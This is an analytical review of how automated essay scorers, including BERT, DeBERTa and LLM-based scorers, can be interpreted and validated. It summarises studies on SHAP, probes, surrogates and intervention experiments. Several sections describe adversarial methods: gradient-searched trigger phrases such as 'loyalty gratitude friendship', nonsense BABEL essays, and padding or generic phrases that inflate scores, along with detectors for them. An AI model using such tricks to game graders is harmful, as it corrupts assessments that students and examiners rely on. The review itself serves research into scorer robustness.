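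A validity argument needs evidence that scores rise with the qualities in the construct and change little with anything outside it. A readable calculation would be the most direct evidence, but it isn't strictly necessary. Nobody can read a human rater's calculation either, so testing organisations instead train raters and study how they score. Being able to read the calculation also isn't enough to show that scores are valid. Anyone could read e-rater's weights, and the experts found that essay length had a weight of 30%.

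An after-the-fact explanation can therefore be enough, provided it is accurate for the essays the program will score. These include unusual essays, such as a long one with a weak argument, which are the hardest to explain accurately. An explanation for a student has to meet a stricter standard, because it must be right about that student's essay, not just about essays on average.

### Gradients

The calculation that adjusts a network's word vectors during training can also help explain a score. It measures how much the score would change if a word's vector changed slightly, which indicates how sensitive the score is to that word. *EXPATS* (2021), a toolkit for building text scorers, connects to software that displays this sensitivity word by word in a web browser.

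Alikaniotis and colleagues used gradients to identify which words in an essay were used well or badly. They ran the essay through their LSTM, treated the highest possible score as the correct one, and calculated how strongly training would adjust each word's vector to match it. They repeated this with the lowest possible score and subtracted the second result from the first. A word counts as well used if its vector would need little change for the essay to reach the top score and a lot for it to reach the bottom one.

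They printed six excerpts with the words coloured by this measure, too few to show how often it is right. It picked out real mistakes, such as the noun in "Being patience", but it also marked "satisfied" as poor in the correct phrase "which leaves the reader satisfied". It also handled proper names badly. If a student used a word correctly in one sentence and incorrectly in another, it could not tell the two uses apart.

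The formula also has a problem that the excerpts don't reveal. With squared error, the push on a word is 2 × s × (distance between the predicted score and the pretended one), where s is the score's sensitivity to that word. The distance is the same for every word in the essay, so the subtraction gives

word value = 2s × [(top score − predicted score) − (predicted score − bottom score)]

Suppose the network predicts a 4 on a scale from 0 to 6. The bracket is 2 − 4 = −2, so a word with a sensitivity of 0.5 gets −2.0 and a word with a sensitivity of 0.1 gets −0.4. Low values are meant to indicate good use, so the more influential word looks better. If the network predicts a 2, the bracket is +2, and the same influential word looks worse. The published formula measures how much a word affects the score, but not whether the word raises or lowers it. An influential good word would therefore look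 bad in an essay with a low predicted score, which may be what happened to "satisfied", though Alikaniotis and colleagues don't give that essay's score.

Plain gradients also describe only very small changes. Imagine a scorer that adds 0.2 points for each sentence up to five and nothing after that. For an essay of eight sentences the slope is zero, which suggests that the number of sentences is irrelevant, although it has added a full point. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slope along a path from an empty baseline to the actual essay:

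credit for an input = (its value − its baseline value) × average slope along the path

In this example, the slope is 0.2 for the first five-eighths of the path and zero for the rest, so the average slope is 0.125 and the credit is 8 × 0.125 = 1 point. The credits always add up to the difference between the essay's score and the baseline's.

Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020), in *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism*, applied the method to two neural scorers trained on ASAP. SKIPFLOW, the network with "neural coherence features", gave no credit to any word after roughly the first 30% of a sample essay about library censorship. The other network, which compares each new essay with stored examples from every score level, spread credit over the whole essay but gave more to words such as "is", "was" and "about" than to words such as "reading" and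 "exercise".

This looks bad for both scorers, but a network can respond to a word in its context, so credit for "was" could in principle reflect a correct verb form. That explanation is less likely because Parekh and colleagues also found that removing many of the low-credit words changed the scores very little, even though it wrecked the grammar. The choice of baseline is another source of doubt, because the path from an empty essay to a real one passes through faded versions of the word vectors that correspond to no text, and the network never trained on anything like them.

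### Attention weights

Attention weights apply to hidden states rather than words, so they don't directly explain a score. In the three-word toy essay, the third word had a weight of 0.58, but this doesn't mean that the word accounts for 58% of the score, because the third hidden state of an LSTM also contains information about the first two words. If two hidden states are identical, moving all the weight from one to the other won't change the score.

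Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and measured how the predictions changed. Larger weights tended to have larger effects, but with many exceptions, and gradients often predicted the effects better. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reviews the dispute over such experiments. Sceptics reported that attention weights did not match gradient-based measures of importance, and that altering the weights did not have the expected effect on predictions. Their critics replied that a fair test must consider the whole model, not just the attention scores. One study in the review found that attention agreed with other measures when a model compared two texts but not when it processed a single one. Most essay scorers process only the essay, so their attention weights are probably weak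 evidence of why an essay got its score.

### SHAP values

SHAP divides a prediction among a model's inputs using a rule from game theory. For each input, it calculates how much the prediction changes once the input's value is known, and averages this over every order in which the inputs could become known.

Suppose a scorer uses only length and spelling, and its average prediction is 3. For one essay, the expected prediction is 4.0 given only the length, 3.4 given only the spelling, and 5.0 given both. Length adds 1.0 if it is considered first and 1.6 if it is considered second, so its SHAP value is the average, 1.3. Spelling adds 0.4 or 1.0, so its SHAP value is 0.7. Adding both values to the average prediction gives 3 + 1.3 + 0.7 = 5, the score the scorer gave the essay.

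Kumar and Boulanger (2020), in *Explainable Automated Essay Scoring*, used SHAP on neural networks that predict style scores from 0 to 6 for the ASAP stories about patience. The networks received 282 named measurements, selected from a pool of 1,592, rather than the text itself, so each SHAP value could be labeled. Word count raised some predicted scores by up to 1.5 points and lowered others by up to 1.0.

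The explanations also exposed faults. The best network raised the scores of essays with many sentence fragments and lowered the scores of essays with none. It also gave a 3 to a single garbled sentence that human raters had scored 1, partly because it had learned to reward essays with few direct objects and the measuring software had missed the direct object in "broke my finger". Nobody could have found these faults from the agreement statistics, and a developer who knows about them can try to fix them.

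Kumar and Boulanger then tested the explanations. 500 times for each essay, they set a random quarter of the measurements to zero, recorded whether the prediction changed by more than 0.1 points, and compared this with the change that the SHAP values implied. For the deepest network, 73% of the changes that the SHAP values implied did occur, but the SHAP values implied only 52% of all the changes that occurred. With a threshold of 0.25 points, these figures rose to 79% and 75%. SHAP values can therefore add up exactly to a score and still be an unreliable guide to how the score would change if the essay were different, which matters if a teacher wants to use them as advice on revision.

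### Matching a transformer's activity to named features

A fine-tuned transformer has no named inputs for SHAP to credit. Fiacco, Adamson and Rosé (2023), in *Towards Extracting and Understanding the Implicit Rubrics*, therefore compared the numbers inside such models with separately measured features. They used four Longformers, transformers that accept long texts, to predict one trait each (organization, main idea, support or language). On writing tasks outside the training data, QWK ranged from 0.78 to 0.84.

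Their method has four steps:

1. Record the numbers that the network computes at its special summary token for each essay.
2. Reduce these to a smaller set of patterns that vary as independently of one another as possible, using a technique called independent component analysis.
3. Do the same with the named features, which include paragraph counts, word lists, and rhetorical relations between clauses such as contrast or evidence.
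4. Correlate every pattern in the network with every group of named features, and count a correlation beyond ±0.2 as a match.

Some of the results fit the trait labels. Rhetorical relations made up 41% of the matched feature groups for the organization model but only 23% for the main idea model. Word lists made up a larger share of matches for the model that scores language (26%) than for any other model, although rhetorical relations made up even more of its matches (30%). All four models had patterns that correlated with simple statistics of the essay, probably mainly the number of paragraphs.

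Other matches involved the demographics of the students' schools, which at first looked alarming. Fiacco and colleagues then found that essays on some writing tasks came only from certain schools. The patterns probably reflected the essay topic rather than who the students were, which the correlations could not have shown.

The threshold of 0.2 is also low. Two measures that correlate at 0.2 share only 4% of their variation, and in small samples such correlations often arise by chance. Fiacco and colleagues compared the models in pairs, and the comparison of the language and support models used 72 essays. With that few, about 9% of unrelated pairs of network patterns and feature groups would pass the threshold, so each pattern would have three or four accidental matches among the 38 feature groups. The larger comparisons are much more trustworthy. The comparison of language and main idea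 used 341 essays, so chance would account for only about two matches in nearly 9,000 pairs.

Even a strong match does not show that the network uses the feature to compute the score. One pattern had a correlation of 0.75 with a group of length and sentence statistics but only −0.13 with the main idea model's predictions. The phrase "implicit rubrics" in the title is therefore too strong, because a rubric determines the score, and much of what a network represents may have almost no effect on it.

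### A surrogate for DeBERTa

A surrogate model is built to reproduce the network's scores from named features, without using the network's internal numbers. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, argue that researchers should measure how well a surrogate reproduces those scores, known as its fidelity, before interpreting it. Interpreting a low-fidelity surrogate mostly explains the surrogate's own scores rather than the network's.

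Hemenway and Wolfe used about 12,700 responses to each of three writing tasks, all by students in grades 6 and 8. Human raters had scored each response for Expression and for Conventions. Hemenway and Wolfe fine-tuned six DeBERTa models, one for each combination of task and trait, and the models' scores agreed with the human scores at a QWK of about 0.78 to 0.89. They built the models for the study and did not use them to report scores to students.

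Next they computed 61 features of each response, covering vocabulary, syntax, readability, cohesion and mechanics, and tried four methods of predicting DeBERTa's scores from them. R² here is the share of the variation in DeBERTa's scores that a method reproduces. It does not measure agreement with human raters.

| Method | How it used the 61 features | R² across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-driven | Averages of six groups chosen in advance | 0.33–0.57 |
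| Hierarchical | Averages of three to ten clusters of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 |
| Factor analysis | At most eight underlying factors | 0.43–0.86 |
| Random forest | All features individually | 0.81–0.95 |

A random forest averages the predictions of decision trees, here 100 of them. Each tree repeatedly splits the responses by the value of a feature, so the forest can represent thresholds and combinations that a weighted sum misses. It was the only method that Hemenway and Wolfe tested on responses it had not been fitted to, which makes its lead more convincing.

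Fidelity this high still allows large errors on single essays. With an R² of 0.95, the typical gap between the forest's score and DeBERTa's is √0.05, or 0.22 standard deviations, and with an R² of 0.81 it is 0.44. An explanation drawn from the forest may describe fairly well how DeBERTa scores most responses and still be wrong for a particular student.

Hemenway and Wolfe then computed SHAP values for the forests. In all six, "cohesion strength" was the most important feature, and "response completeness" was always near the top. Both features partly measure length, although their names suggest organization and development. Cohesion strength combines the overlap in words between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. Response completeness is the number of sentences divided by five, with a maximum of 1, so a three-sentence response gets 0.6 and any response of five or more sentences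 gets 1.

The forests for the two traits relied largely on the same features. Of the 20 most important features for Expression, 17 were also among the top 20 for Conventions on the first writing task, 15 on the second and 18 on the third. The forests differed mainly in emphasis, with vocabulary counting for more in Expression, and clause length, readability and control of sentence structure counting for more in Conventions. Some overlap is expected because students who write well in one respect often write well in others.

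### Why Expression matched its rubric and Conventions did not

To compare the forests with the rubrics, one researcher listed in advance which features belonged to each part of each rubric. Hemenway and Wolfe then took the 15 most important features for a model and calculated the share of their total importance that came from listed features. That share was 90% to 95% for Expression but only 12% to 18% for Conventions.

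Hemenway and Wolfe offer three possible causes for the Conventions models' low figure, and they reject the conclusion that only the Expression models score what they should. The Conventions models may really rely on general qualities such as cohesion, the mechanics features may be too crude, or the researcher's list may be incomplete.

There are good reasons to doubt the features. The grammar count covers only certain cases of subject–verb agreement, the punctuation measure covers things like repeated full stops and misplaced spaces, and none of the mechanics measures described checks spelling. If DeBERTa did lower a Conventions score for misspellings, the forest would have no spelling feature, so it would attribute the difference to whatever tends to accompany good spelling, perhaps the length of the response.

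The lists matter just as much. Suppose the Expression and Conventions models had identical feature importance: 60% for cohesion strength, 25% for vocabulary and 15% for sentence control. If the Expression list includes the first two features and the Conventions list only the last, correspondence is 85% for the Expression model and 15% for the Conventions model. The real models share most of their leading features, and cohesion strength comes first in both, so much of the gap probably comes from the lists. Hemenway and Wolfe also designed several of the composite features with the rubrics in mind, which makes a high figure for Expression easier to get. The 90% to 95% for Expression is no stronger as evidence for validity than the 12% to 18% for Conventions is as evidence against it.

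High fidelity doesn't show what DeBERTa computes, either. Suppose a network scores essays only on argument quality, in a population where that quality correlates 0.9 with some combination of length and vocabulary. A surrogate given only length and vocabulary would reach an R² of 0.81, and SHAP would assign all the credit to those two features. A network that actually counted words could produce the same R². Researchers can't distinguish the two networks using ordinary essays, so they have to alter essays and see how the scores change.

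The study does support the narrower claim that, on ordinary responses to these three tasks, DeBERTa's scores closely follow a set of fairly simple features, and that the Expression and Conventions scores follow many of the same ones. This is reason enough for a testing programme that reports the two traits separately to check whether correcting a student's spelling and grammar raises the Conventions score.

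### Looking at internal states directly

Since late 2025, researchers have examined what large language models compute while they process essays. The simplest tool is a probe, a small regression that predicts human scores from the numbers inside a model without changing the model. Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Activations as Features*, trained probes on seven ASAP tasks and tested them on the eighth. They fitted a separate probe to each attention head, one of the units that carry out attention within a layer. The best probes had an average QWK of 0.654, compared with 0.597 for the best earlier cross-task system.

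The comparison is unfair, as Chi and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose the best head by its results on the test essays. One of their models has 1,024 heads, so the best one will look good partly by luck. The probes do show that models not trained to score essays contain information about essay quality, but not that a model would use this information if asked for a score.

Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, tested whether language models use information about writing quality as well as whether they encode it. They studied 25 models on 75 responses from BESTEP, a Taiwanese test of academic English. Probes predicted the human scores well for the longest writing task, with an average R² of 0.77 at the best layer, and less well for the shortest, with an average of 0.43.

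To find out how the models represent separate criteria, the researchers took 26 highly rated responses and had another language model write versions that were each worse in one respect, such as grammar or vocabulary. Two trained raters checked all 104 worsened versions and correctly identified the affected quality every time. For each criterion, the average difference between a model's internal numbers for the originals and for the worsened versions gives a direction. In the two longer tasks, the directions for different criteria were clearly distinguishable.

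Huang and colleagues then added these directions to a model's internal numbers as it scored a damaged response. If grammar and vocabulary worked as separate controls, the grammar direction should best restore the score of a response with damaged grammar. Five of the six directions raised scores, by 0.17 to 0.36 points on average. But the matching direction raised them by only 0.007 points more than a mismatched one, less than 2% of the effect.

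Directions can differ and still have the same effect on the score. Suppose the grammar direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the vocabulary direction is (0.8, 0, 0.6). A probe can easily tell them apart, but if the model's score depends only on the first number, adding either one raises the score by the same amount. Huang and colleagues describe the result as one shared control with several handles. The direction for spelling and punctuation had the strongest effect, while the direction for the relevance of the argument had no detectable effect.

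Noise in the directions explains some of this, since each came from only 5 to 12 pairs of responses. Among the most reliably measured quarter of directions, the matching direction's advantage rose to about 8%, which is still small. The models may be merging criteria that the rubric separates, or they may have learned the human habit of letting an overall impression influence every judgment. Huang and colleagues could not tell which, because the 75 responses had only overall scores.

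These findings apply only indirectly to programs like the DeBERTa scorers. None of the 25 models had been fine-tuned to score essays or follow instructions, and their scores had a median correlation of just 0.41 with the human ones. The seven that agreed best with raters showed the same shared control, but even they were not good scorers. A more general problem is that altering a model's internal numbers can change its answer through a route that was inactive before the alteration, as in a case described in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026). Raising a score by adding a direction therefore doesn't prove that the model normally arrives at its scores that way.

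### Making part of the calculation readable

Some developers change what the network predicts instead of trying to explain a finished one. *Through the Sentence Lens* (Mora Melanchthon, Keller and Horbach, 2026) bases its explanations on sentence-level predictions. In *EssayCBM* (Chaudhary, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a network scores eight writing concepts, and the grade is computed from those scores by a rule that a teacher can inspect. The teacher can correct a concept score and see the new grade at once. The system remains competitive with ordinary neural scorers.

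This makes the last step as readable as Page's regression. The step from the essay to the eight concept scores is still a neural network and has all the difficulties of the DeBERTa models. A teacher can see exactly how much a low concept score lowered the final score, but not whether the network based that concept score on the concept or on the student's spelling.

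## Do neural scorers respond to the qualities that rubrics name?

Fine-tuned neural scorers can respond strongly to spelling errors and scrambled words, but shuffling an essay's sentences barely changes their scores. Large language models respond more to sentence order, though still weakly. Much less is known about how scorers respond to argument quality, because it is hard to make an argument worse without also changing the language.

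These findings come from interventions, experiments that change one quality of an essay, hold the rest fixed, and compare the change in score with what the rubric implies. If a researcher replaces the good reasons in an essay with bad ones of the same length, a network that responds to the quality of the argument should lower its score, and one that only counts words should not. The effect of such a change is

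effect = average of (score of altered essay − score of original essay)

over all the essays tested. An average near zero can hide large changes in opposite directions, so the size of the individual changes matters too.

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, distinguish two kinds of failure. A scorer is overstable if it gives about the same score after an edit that should change it. For example, the letter about computers still gets a 3 after someone scrambles its sentences. A scorer is oversensitive if its score changes after an edit that shouldn't matter, such as when adding the word "friendship" raises that letter to a 4.

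Both terms assume that someone knows how the score should respond to a change in the text. New misspellings, for example, should lower a score only if the rubric covers spelling. It is also hard to change only one feature of a response. Huang and colleagues had a language model worsen a response's spelling and punctuation while keeping its grammar intact, but the new version also lost the capital letters at the start of sentences.

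### When is length a fair sign of quality?

Critics have long complained that scoring programs give essays higher scores for being longer. The ETS researchers Attali and Burstein acknowledged that scores based on length alone could agree with raters' scores almost as well as raters' scores agree with each other, but would not be valid.

In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman argues that the short timed essay creates this problem. He compared College Board data with results from tests he had given at MIT. Length accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores when students had 25 minutes (a correlation of roughly 0.63 to 0.77), about 20% when they had an hour (roughly 0.45), and 10% or less when they had 72 hours (at most about 0.32). In a separate study of untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words, length accounted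 for only 1.7%.

These tests differed in their writers and tasks as well as in the time allowed, and a word limit weakens the correlation by itself because it makes essays more alike in length. Perelman's main point holds whichever of these causes were responsible. If the link between length and quality varies this much with test conditions, a program that learned it from half-hour essays will misjudge essays written under other conditions.

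Length is a fair sign of development when students have little time and no word limit, and when the extra words add something that earns credit under the rubric. Two sentences on how computers improve access to entertainment would improve the letter about computers, but repeating "so as you can see" a fourth time would only make it longer. Length stops being a fair sign when everyone must write about the same amount, or when students learn that padding raises their scores.

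The writing researcher Paul Deane offered a different defence, arguing that students who produce text fluently have more attention left for argument and audience. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, replies that the evidence comes mostly from children writing for 12 or 15 minutes, and that such studies concentrated on the effort of handwriting and spelling. He argues that for adults at a keyboard, a test that rewards fluency is partly a typing test.

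Human raters may also give length more credit than it deserves. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) found a correlation of 0.73 between essay length and human scores, but a median correlation of only 0.42 between length and the scores of language models given no scored examples. After controlling for the models' scores, length still correlated at 0.64 with human scores. These correlations can't show whether the raters rewarded length itself or saw development in the longer essays that the models missed.

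### Nonsense essays

ETS looked for weaknesses in e-rater long before neural scorers appeared. In a study published in 2002, Donald Powers and colleagues invited 27 people to write essays that the program would score wrongly. The most successful essay repeated the same paragraph 37 times.

In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates created the BABEL Generator, a program that turns one to three keywords into a meaningless essay full of long, rare words. One essay contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." They built the program in four weeks, working from ETS's published description of e-rater's features. Its essays got high scores from all four scoring programs they could try, including e-rater and EASE.

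Perelman tested e-rater by submitting 38 BABEL essays to a practice website for the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for admission to graduate school. All received at least a 4 out of 6, and 16 received a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, close to the site's limit of 1,000. The article doesn't give the lengths of the other 22 essays, so this pattern is only weak evidence that length caused the top scores. But the experiment does show that a meaningless essay could receive a 6.

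ETS later built a filter to catch BABEL essays. Perelman points out that e-rater still gave many of them moderate or high scores, and that students could not have used the generator in an exam. He worries more about coaching, since students can memorise rare words and pad their paragraphs without any software.

Nonsense essays show less about why a program gives a high score, because they differ from real essays in many ways at once. The reason also differs between scorers. Parekh and colleagues submitted a nonsense essay from the BABEL generator to two neural scorers as a story about patience, and it got 22 and 18 out of 30. Perelman had attributed BABEL essays' high scores to rare words, but one of the scorers counted "legerdemain" and "propinquity" against the essay and common words such as "celebration" in its favor.

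### Do neural networks use length?

Most neural scorers have no explicit feature for length, but Jeon and Strube (2021), in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, suspected that they use length anyway. Essay length correlates with human scores at an average of 0.70 across the ASAP tasks and 0.59 across the tasks in a set of TOEFL essays.

To see how well a model could do by relying on length, they changed one step in a simple recurrent network. They divided the sum of the hidden states by the average word count of all essays on the task, rather than by the essay's own word count, so longer essays get larger totals. If the average length were three words, repeating the three-word toy essay once would now raise its score from 4.7 to 5.5 out of 6.

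On ASAP, this change raised the mean QWK from 0.736 to 0.766, about the same as the 0.764 that more elaborate neural models achieved. On TOEFL, where length predicts scores less well, accuracy went from 64.2% to 64.0%. Jeon and Strube take this difference as evidence that earlier networks may also have benefited from the correlation between length and scores in ASAP.

The results for individual tasks make this less convincing. About 70% of the total gain on ASAP came from task 8, where QWK rose from 0.536 to 0.706 and the correlation between length and score is unusually low. The average gain on the other seven tasks was only 0.011. Perhaps the new step mainly made the network easier to train on very long essays. With XLNet, a pretrained transformer, the same change made almost no difference on either dataset, which could mean that XLNet's representation already contained the length or that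 the model did not need it.

Jeon and Strube's proposed remedy compares how often each word occurs in the new essay with how often it occurs in low-, middle- and high-scoring essays. For each group the model computes

difference = Σ p(word) × log(p(word) / q(word))

where p is a word's share of all the words in that group and q is its share in the new essay. Adding these three numbers raised the XLNet model's QWK on ASAP to 0.786 and its accuracy on TOEFL to 72.8%. Jeon and Strube did not test whether the scores had become less dependent on length. They may not have, because a short essay leaves out more of each group's words, which tends to increase all three differences.

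### Deleting words and shuffling sentences

Parekh and colleagues also used integrated gradients to test their two scorers, SKIPFLOW and the memory network that compares essays with stored examples, for overstability. They deleted words from the essays, starting with those that integrated gradients gave the least credit for the score. On average, SKIPFLOW's score stayed within one point of the original with only 31% of the words left, and the memory network's did so with 51%. In one story about patience, they kept the 40% of words with the most credit. SKIPFLOW gave the resulting jumble 21 out of 30, a point more than the full story, and the memory network gave both versions 18.

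Singla and colleagues tested three neural scorers (SKIPFLOW, a memory network and a BERT-based model) on 100 essays from each of the eight ASAP tasks. Shuffling the sentences changed the scores by 10% for SKIPFLOW, 2% for the memory network and 3% for BERT, and nearly half of the scores that changed went up. Shuffling individual words had similarly small effects. They concluded that the models behave like bag-of-words models, which use the words in a text but not their order.

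The deletion results need more careful interpretation because the researchers deleted the words that mattered least to the model. Deleting 40% of the words this way changed the memory network's scores by less than 1%, whereas scores fell by 20% in an earlier study that deleted a similar number at random. The network therefore does respond to random deletions, but it can produce almost the same score from a subset of the words, which is still a serious fault when those words don't form sentences.

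Adding false facts to an essay is a weaker test. One essay's score rose from 24 to 25 out of 30 with SKIPFLOW and from 21 to 22 with BERT, and stayed at 18 with the memory network, after a passage containing the claim that the world is flat was added to the start. But the passage also made the essay longer and interrupted it. Comparing it with a true but equally irrelevant passage would show whether the falsehood made any difference.

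Singla and colleagues showed two experienced raters 50 examples from each test next to the originals and asked which way the scores should move. For every overstability test except word replacement, both raters said the score should fall in every example, often because they could no longer understand the text. This is stronger evidence of overstability than the models' results alone. However, seeing both versions together makes the damage obvious, and the raters judged only the direction of the change, not how much a shuffled essay should lose.

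### A few added words

For oversensitivity, Singla and colleagues looked for triggers, short strings of words that change the score of almost any essay they are added to. The search starts with "the the the" and replaces one word at a time. For each possible replacement, the program estimates the change in score from the slope of the score with respect to the word's vector:

estimated change = (new word's vector − old word's vector) · slope

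If the old vector is (0.1, 0.3), the new one is (0.4, 0.1) and the slope is (2, −1), the estimate is 0.3 × 2 + (−0.2) × (−1) = 0.8. The program keeps the most promising words and tries them on batches of essays.

Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised SKIPFLOW's score for every essay on task 5, by half the score range on average. Adding "grandkids auditory auditory" lowered 97% of its scores on task 2, by an average of 0.3 of the range. The success rates varied widely, though. These are the percentages of essays whose scores rose after the addition of a three-word trigger:

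| Scorer | Task 1 (350 words) | Task 4 (150 words) | Task 6 (150 words) | Task 7 (250 words) | Task 8 (650 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKIPFLOW | 68 | 100 | 86 | 56 | 43 |
| BERT | 71 | 89 | 66 | 55 | 46 |
| Memory network | 67 | 89 | 86 | 60 | 41 |

The triggers worked best on the shortest essays, where three words make up 2% of the text, and worst on the longest. The table counts any increase, and three random words might also raise the scores of many essays. The figures of 41% to 60% on tasks 7 and 8 are therefore weak evidence of oversensitivity, while those near 100% are strong evidence.

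Many triggers were rare words that occurred mostly in essays with one particular score. On task 4, for example, "homesickness" was associated with the top score and the misspelling "conclution" with the lowest. Such a word may help predict the score when a student chooses it while writing an answer, but not when someone pastes it into an unrelated sentence. Finding a trigger requires access to the model's gradients, but anyone can use it afterwards. About 80% of triggers also worked on a different task from their original one.

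Singla and colleagues proposed two defences that flag suspicious essays without changing the scorer. The first relies on the finding that trigger words received about three times as much credit as ordinary words. A small LSTM processes the credit of each word in turn and classifies the essay as containing a trigger or not. It was right 94.3% of the time on average, even with triggers not in its training data.

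That figure comes from tests in which half of the essays contained triggers. Suppose only 100 of 100,000 essays contain them, and the detector correctly classifies 94.3% of essays with triggers and 94.3% of those without. It would catch about 94 of the 100 but also flag about 5,700 essays without triggers, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. Human raters could check every flagged essay, but at considerable cost.

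The second defence uses GPT-2, an early language model, to measure how surprising an essay's wording is, and flags essays that are far more surprising than normal ones. On task 2 it flagged all the shuffled and BABEL essays, 82.5% of the essays with replaced words, and 0.9% of normal essays.

### Conventions, complexity and organization

In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) tied their interventions more closely to rubrics. They compared the criteria of five assessments of English, including TOEFL and IELTS, and found three qualities common to all five: conventions and accuracy, complexity of language, and organization and development. They then altered each quality in 1,100 TOEFL essays.

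Software introduced the errors, for example by misspelling or swapping 30% of the words in half of the sentences. GPT-4 Turbo corrected the errors in other copies, then rewrote essays in more complex or simpler language. To disrupt organization, the researchers shuffled the sentences within each paragraph or across the whole essay. They checked GPT-4 Turbo's versions with seven measurements and found that correcting errors barely changed vocabulary or syntax.

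The table gives the average change in score on a scale from 1 to 5. The first three models are transformers fine-tuned on 9,900 scored essays. The other three are language models that received no scored examples. The last row gives agreement with human scores on the original essays.

| Change to the essay | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | +1.03 | +0.99 | +0.99 | +0.64 | +0.92 | +0.64 |
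| Spelling errors added | −0.92 | −0.79 | −0.92 | −0.76 | −0.80 | −0.56 |
| Subject–verb errors added | −0.22 | −0.45 | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| Words swapped | −1.26 | −1.13 | −1.24 | −0.59 | −0.80 | −0.41 |
| More complex language | +0.42 | +0.24 | +0.33 | +0.27 | +0.66 | +1.19 |
| Simpler language | −0.69 | −0.35 | −0.27 | +0.01 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Sentences shuffled within paragraphs | −0.01 | −0.19 | −0.06 | −0.31 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
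| Sentences shuffled across the essay | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.42 | −0.29 | −0.19 |
| QWK with human scores | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The fine-tuned models agreed with raters far better than the language models did, but they barely lowered an essay's score when its sentences were shuffled. This is probably because students rarely write sentences in random order, so the training essays do little to teach a network that order matters. Because the network can predict ratings well from language alone, it can score these essays accurately without learning about order.

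The drop of more than a point when words were swapped contradicts the earlier conclusion that neural scorers are bag-of-words models. Wang and colleagues note the conflict but don't resolve it. One possible reason is that the raters of TOEFL essays judged command of English, so grammatical word order helped predict their scores, while half of the ASAP tasks are scored for content. A scorer's sensitivity to word order may therefore depend as much on the ratings it was trained on as on its design.

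The language models respond to a wider range of qualities, but Wang and colleagues go further than their numbers support when they conclude that the models' reasoning is more fully in line with the rubrics. Shuffling an essay's sentences lowered GPT-4's score by 0.29 points, less than subject–verb errors did. On a second set of essays, by English learners in grades 8 to 12, the same shuffling lowered GPT-3.5's score by only 0.18 points and RoBERTa's by 0.10. No human raters scored the altered essays, so it isn't clear how large the drop should have been.

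Complex language raises a similar doubt. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote one student's plain wish to open a shop as a plan to "inaugurate my own boutique", and called the shop an "emporium". Llama 3 70B scored essays rewritten this way 1.19 points higher on average. The rubrics include control of vocabulary as well as range, and many raters would probably find such language pretentious. Language models may also favour text written by a language model, and this experiment can't separate that effect from a preference for complexity.

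Training can make a language model agree much more closely with raters. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 50 to 800 scored essays, and with a few hundred it agreed with raters about as well as BERT did. They report that it stayed sensitive to the rubric's qualities throughout. The results for organization were less consistent. Among the English learners' essays, shuffling text within paragraphs lowered scores by 0.18 points after training on 100 or 400 essays, but didn't lower them after training on 200.

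Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo for written feedback on original and altered essays, and had three annotators try to detect the change from the feedback alone. The annotators detected all the rewrites in complex language and 80% of the swapped words, but only 20% of the essays with sentences shuffled throughout. They suggest that the model criticised the organization of nearly every essay, so its comments on the shuffled ones didn't stand out.

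Scorers that cut off long essays are at a further disadvantage. In *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models*, Ormerod and Kehat (2025) call truncation a serious validity concern because judging organization requires the whole essay.

Wang and colleagues left out relevance to the question and fulfilment of the task, both of which TOEFL's rubric covers. They could change an essay's language alone, but they couldn't change the content while keeping the language the same. Experts could write matched pairs of essays that give strong and weak reasons in similar language, but this would cost much more. Without such pairs, these results don't show whether any of the models would score a well-written bad argument lower than an equally well-written good one.

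### Repetition and padding

Repeating a whole response is one of the simplest ways to separate length from content, because it adds words but no new ideas. When Ravindran and Choi (2025) did this to responses scored by a transformer, the scores rose by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6, nearly a fifth of the range.

Silveira, Barbosa and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Universal Adversarial Attacks Against Transformers-Based Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, used the format of Brazil's national university entrance exam to test tricks that students could discover themselves. A BERT scorer gave 800 out of 1,000 points to an essay that repeated a generic conclusion full of adjectives and adverbs, and a fine-tuned version of Phi-3, a small Microsoft language model, gave it 560. Repetition didn't work against Google's Gemini, but Gemini gave 640 points to a short list of adjectives,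 so resistance to one trick is poor evidence of resistance to others.

The most favourable results come from Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, who tested a system in which language models identify features of a response and a regression turns them into a score from 1 to 5. The test describes difficult situations, such as two friends quarrelling over a group project, and asks students how they would respond. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 short responses and had the system score them again:

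| Added text | Average words | Average score | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 | |
| The whole response again | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A sentence naming the skill tested | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A summary of the situation | 96 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| A stock phrase about being respectful | 66 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

The effect size d is the average change in score, measured in standard deviations. Repetition lowered scores slightly, whereas Ravindran and Choi had found a large increase. The type of model or the test may explain the difference. The responses in this test average 54 words, and the system scores them for specific behaviours, such as suggesting a way to settle the conflict. Repeating the text doesn't add any of these behaviours.

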